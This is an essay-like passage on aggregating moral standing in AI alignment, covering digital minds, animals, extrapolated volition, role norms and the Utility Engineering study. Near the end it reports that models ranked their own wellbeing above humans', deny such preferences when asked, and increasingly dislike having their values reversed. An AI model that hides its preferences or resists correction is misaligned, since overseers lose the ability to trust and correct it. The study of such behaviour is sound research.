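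Digital minds make it harder to decide whose views count and how to combine them, since copies with an equal say could outvote everyone else. Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to exclude them just because they would win, and compares such an exclusion to the white minority's exclusion of the black majority in South Africa under apartheid. A utilitarian system that counted the welfare of AI systems would have much the same problem. He concludes that who counts may matter more than whether a system follows society's views or a fixed theory.

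Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) similarly argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views only moves the moral work of weighing considerations to another place, often one where it is harder to see. (The three choices come from a different Baum, Seth Baum.)

A system that follows society's views also gives people a reason to change those views, or to change society. Baum notes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that someone could even do this through fertility policy or genocide. W has a similar problem, because a system can raise W by deciding which beings exist.

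### Moret's sentientist proposal

The best-known scheme for learning values from people is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under this scheme, a superintelligent system would do what humanity would agree it wanted if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The system would determine this by modelling people's minds, without altering anyone's brain. In Baum's terms, the scheme gives standing only to humans.

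In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes instead extrapolating the volitions of all beings with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Yudkowsky's defenders say this is unnecessary, because humans would care about animals after enough reflection if animals ought to matter. Moret replies by imagining a company that extrapolates only the volition of its chief executive, or only the volitions of men. The executive might turn out to care about everyone equally, but nobody else would want to depend on that. Moret thinks hens have more reason to worry than the executive's fellow humans would, given how people treat hens now.

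A civilisation that neglected other minds could also cause harm on a much larger scale than farming does. It might spread wild animals to other planets for the beauty of it, or run detailed simulations full of suffering. Digital minds are easy to copy, and people could easily overlook their suffering. Moret argues that the system would almost certainly prevent such outcomes if the victims' own volitions guided it, since few desires are stronger than the desire to escape extreme pain.

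Moret's proposed system acts at each moment on the volitions of those who already exist, and includes new beings once they appear. If it tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create huge numbers of minds with trivial wishes, as a system maximising W would. Under Moret's proposal, the existing volitions would reflect the knowledge that newcomers will share control, which is a good reason not to create many minds that want red buttons pressed.

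This removes one of W's worst problems, though perhaps not entirely. An existing group that wanted more influence could still favour creating minds that agreed with it, and other groups might do the same in response. The protection against suffering also starts only once the victims exist and the system recognises them as sentient.

Moret discusses several objections:

- **Predators:** Yudkowsky worries that animals' volitions might lead to consequences we wouldn't like, and a fox presumably wants to kill hens. Moret replies that the wishes of the potential victims would heavily outweigh the wishes of predators.
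- **Democracy:** Most people would probably vote against giving animals equal consideration. Moret replies that democratic principles support giving a say to everyone whom a decision affects, and a superintelligent system would affect hens too.
- **Identity:** The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that acting on such heavily extrapolated values would amount to replacing humanity. Moret replies that only the models of our minds have to change.

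The reply about predators depends on some way of adding up volitions, but Moret's definition leaves open how much each one counts. If each counted equally and nematodes qualified, nematode volitions would outnumber human ones by about 60 billion to one, on Grilo's estimate of the nematode population. Weighting the volitions by sentience would bring back s and its exponent.

Moret also has doubts about putting the proposal into practice. A system that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and then misjudge whether they were suffering, whereas a system that ignored them would have less reason to create them. If an error reversed the sign of the goal, a better goal would lead to a worse outcome. Pushing for the proposal against people who preferred the human-only version could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. He therefore doesn't claim that trying to implement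 it would be best overall.

More basically, it may be meaningless to ask what a hen would want if she understood as much as a superintelligent system. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans who serve ants as faithfully as they can. In one scenario, a council studies what the ants would want if they could understand human knowledge. After some controversy, it decides that they would like to travel close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. It is unclear whether the council has discovered anything about ants. Moret accepts that a squirrel's extrapolated preferences might be weird, but doesn't think this justifies leaving squirrels out. That is fair, but it is a stronger reason to care about squirrels than to extrapolate their preferences.

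### Norms for particular roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up the search for a combined set of preferences. They want people to negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays, such as driver or general assistant. Developers would then align each system with the standards for its role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road rather than calculate which route does the most good for humanity.

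They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the preferred ones. But people usually judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which would make their own lives go best. Developers use these preferences as evidence about the standard they want the model to meet.

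For an assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would be uncertain about what its user wants and wouldn't assume that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. If she had to choose between two careers that neither of them could rank, it would help her make an informed choice without pretending to know the answer. It would let her values develop without manipulating them, and it would refuse to harm other people for her.

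Part of their case is practical. Inferring everyone's preferences and planning the whole world around them would take an impossible amount of computation, whereas a system can learn to follow a limited set of rules. No developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial maximiser has an incentive to do so, and building one would concentrate a dangerous amount of power. It also seems easier for people to agree on some rules than on a scale that ranks all possible outcomes. Where they can't agree, each group can often run its own systems, provided these don't do much harm to others.

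They also have a moral reason, which is that people should be able to accept the standards that govern them. In one of their examples, most users would enjoy a model that wrote stories copied from copyrighted books. Adding up enjoyment would favour the copying, but a fair agreement might give the copyright holders a veto.

Hens fare badly under norms set by agreement. They can't negotiate, threaten to withdraw or object to an unreasonable rule, and the farmers, shops and customers who could agree on standards for a barn robot all have an interest in cheap eggs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for hypothetical agreements, in which somebody could represent the hens. But someone would have to decide whether hens get a representative and how much to concede to that representative, and these are again choices about standing and aggregation. Role-specific norms remove the need for s and for a common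 unit in most everyday cases, partly because they leave out the beings for whom W needed them.

### Exchange rates in language models' choices

Existing language models don't maximise W, but their choices may imply a ranking of whose lives matter most. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such rankings in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would appear as indifference.

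They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average, μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal averages are each chosen half the time, and the more the averages differ, the more predictable the choice. This fitted the larger models better than the smaller ones, and fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed cycles in the largest models.

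To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes consisting of N units of some good, such as lives in a particular country. They fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to each good and calculated how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was willing to give up roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan, and roughly 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

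The goods can also be animal species, so the method could in principle produce an exchange rate between humans and hens. That rate would not be f(s), because on a logarithmic curve saving a second life adds as much as going from 1,000 lives to 2,000, whereas in W every similar life adds the same amount. If two goods have different values of a, their exchange rate also depends on how many lives are at stake.

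The logarithm also makes the rates sensitive to small errors. If two goods share the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. If a were 0.5, an invented figure, a rate of 10 to 1 would correspond to a d of about 1.15. Raising or lowering d by 0.35 would change the rate to about 20 to 1 or 5 to 1. An error of that size would be small, since most of the fitted utilities lie roughly between −3 and 3. A model's ranking of the countries is therefore probably more reliable than the 10 to 1 rate.

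Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's utilities depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, changed the labels of the options and put the questions after long passages of computer code. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, so the answers are not just noise.

They could still be partly a product of the forced choice, as the experiment by Mahajan and colleagues suggests. Somebody who thinks a Japanese and an American life matter equally, but has to choose between them, needs a tie-breaker, and a slight but consistent one could look like a preference. It is also unclear how much the utilities guide what models do. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.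 But Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better for a cause they ranked high than for one they ranked low.

So a model that denies preferring Japanese lives, chooses them under pressure and does nothing to promote them presents the same problem as the environmentalist who drives too fast. We have to decide whether the denial, the choice or the inaction reflects its value before we can say whether that value is bad. Even so, nobody deliberately chose these exchange rates, and a developer who declines to choose weights may still end up with a system that has them.

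Mazeika and colleagues propose replacing a model's utilities with those of a citizens' assembly. In their experiment, they drew profiles of citizens from United States census data and had language models vote in each citizen's place. They then trained a model to match the proportion of votes for each outcome. They report that this reduced political bias and carried over to new questions. The method involves all of Baum's choices. The census determines who has standing, which excludes animals and people outside the United States. The language models do the measuring, and the results are combined by counting votes.

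### What the alternatives remove and what they keep

People have proposed several ways to use a function like W without letting it determine every decision, or to put off choosing one. Each removes some of the difficulties but leaves others.

| Alternative | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty over several functions | Having to pick one exponent or one reading of m | Which functions to include, and what to do when they disagree |
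| Voting or bargaining among moral views | Control by whichever view has the largest numbers | Cycles, baselines and the choice of who votes |
| Fixed constraints | Killing, replacing or rewriting beings to raise W | Everything the constraints don't cover |
| Limited optimisation | Much of the error from searching too widely | Errors in W itself, and many missed benefits |
| Deferring to later reflection | Fixing today's mistakes permanently | Who reflects, how, and what happens meanwhile |

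Peter Eckersley is associated with the idea that a system should be uncertain between several objective functions instead of having a single one. The result then depends on how the system uses that uncertainty. Averaging the functions doesn't help much, because whichever assigns the largest numbers tends to dominate. With soil animals, a 1% chance of a low exponent dominated the average.

The system could instead act only when a change is an improvement under every function. Suppose it can raise 100 caged hens from a match of −0.5 to 0 for eighteen months, at some loss to humans. The hens' gain adds 75 × 0.3^α to W, which is about 41 if α is 0.5, 22.5 if α is 1 and 6.75 if α is 2. If the loss to humans is 5, the change is an improvement under all three functions. If the loss is 10, it isn't an improvement when α is 2, so the system does nothing. This rule prevents a single strange function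 from determining what the system does, but it favours leaving things as they are, which here means leaving the hens in cages. It also doesn't fully avoid Arrhenius's theorems, since one of them applies even to rankings that leave some options uncompared.

**Voting or bargaining among moral views.** We could treat moral views as parties in a parliament, with votes in proportion to how likely we think each is to be true. If we gave a 1% chance to a view on which nematodes matter enormously, it would get 1% of the votes, however large the numbers it assigns. We wouldn't need a common unit for comparing what is at stake on different views.

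But if votes ignore the stakes, a party that hardly cares can outvote one for which the decision is a catastrophe. Votes among parties can also cycle, just as Ann's, Bob's and Carol's did. Bargaining would let the parties trade, so the defenders of W might give way on small matters in return for a ban on cages. To judge whether a bargain is fair, however, we have to know what each party would get without one. The defenders of W would be in a weaker bargaining position if they started from a world full of cages than if they started from a world without them.

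A developer could give a system **fixed constraints**, telling it to raise W without killing anyone, deceiving anyone or altering people's desires against their will. This deals directly with the cases of the forty-year-old man and the billionaire's pill. It also protects rights for their own sake, which W can't do.

A system that may never risk violating a constraint can hardly act, because nearly every large action has a tiny chance of leading to a death. If the system may risk a violation when the probability is low enough, someone has to set the limit. Constraints can also conflict with each other, as protected values do.

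A maximiser will pursue its goal to extremes in whatever ways its constraints allow. In one of Conitzer's scenarios, humans may never modify ant hills, which are sacred, but may do anything else for the ants' benefit. The humans spread through the galaxy and devote every planet they settle to protecting the ants on Earth from disease, meteorites and the ageing of the sun. Conitzer points out that the ants, who don't know what a planet is, might have liked to live on some of the others, even in slightly different hills, but the rule makes this impossible.

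**Limited optimisation.** We could restrict how hard a system searches instead of what it may do. In the earlier example of rare large errors, picking the best of 100 options gave a much better result on average than picking the best of 10,000. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept numerical rewards for limited systems that work in a narrow setting where people are willing to trade one value against another.

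Limiting a system also prevents it from doing some good. Conitzer imagines humans who may take only actions that the ants would recognise. When a deadly fungus arrives, they lead infected ants away from the colony but are forbidden to develop an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse. Loosening the limits to allow the treatment might also allow what happens in another of his scenarios, where humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters build vast anteater farms and release the animals next to the colonies to spear them. The ants could neither have foreseen the farms nor understood an explanation of them. It would be hard to write a rule, in terms the ants could understand, that permitted the treatment and prohibited the farms.

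**Deferring to later reflection.** Since nobody knows the right function, we could keep powerful systems from committing the world to one until people have thought about it longer. This would avoid locking in today's views, which Moret compares to having an AI system enforce ancient or medieval values forever.

Baum doubts that longer reflection reliably leads to better values. The philosopher David Benatar thought carefully about procreation and concluded that it is always wrong, which implies that humanity should die out, a view few people hold before reflecting. A designer would also have to decide when people have reflected enough and whether they should reflect alone or in groups, since groups can encourage both kindness and conformity.

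Deferral only works if the system accepts the conclusion when it comes. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to consider a future in which one of their own preferences had reversed. In larger models, dislike of such a future tended to increase more with the strength of the preference. They don't claim that present models resist having their values changed, but a system that is supposed to wait for our verdict must not mind which one we reach.

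We would also need a policy to follow while we reflect. If each caged hen lives eighteen months, more than six generations would live and die during ten years of reflection. We could give hens more room now without settling on an exponent, because the change is reversible and would rate as an improvement under nearly every function that gives hens a positive weight, if the cost is low enough. Filling the galaxy with satisfied minds could be hard to reverse, because those minds might be the ones who did the rest of the reflecting.
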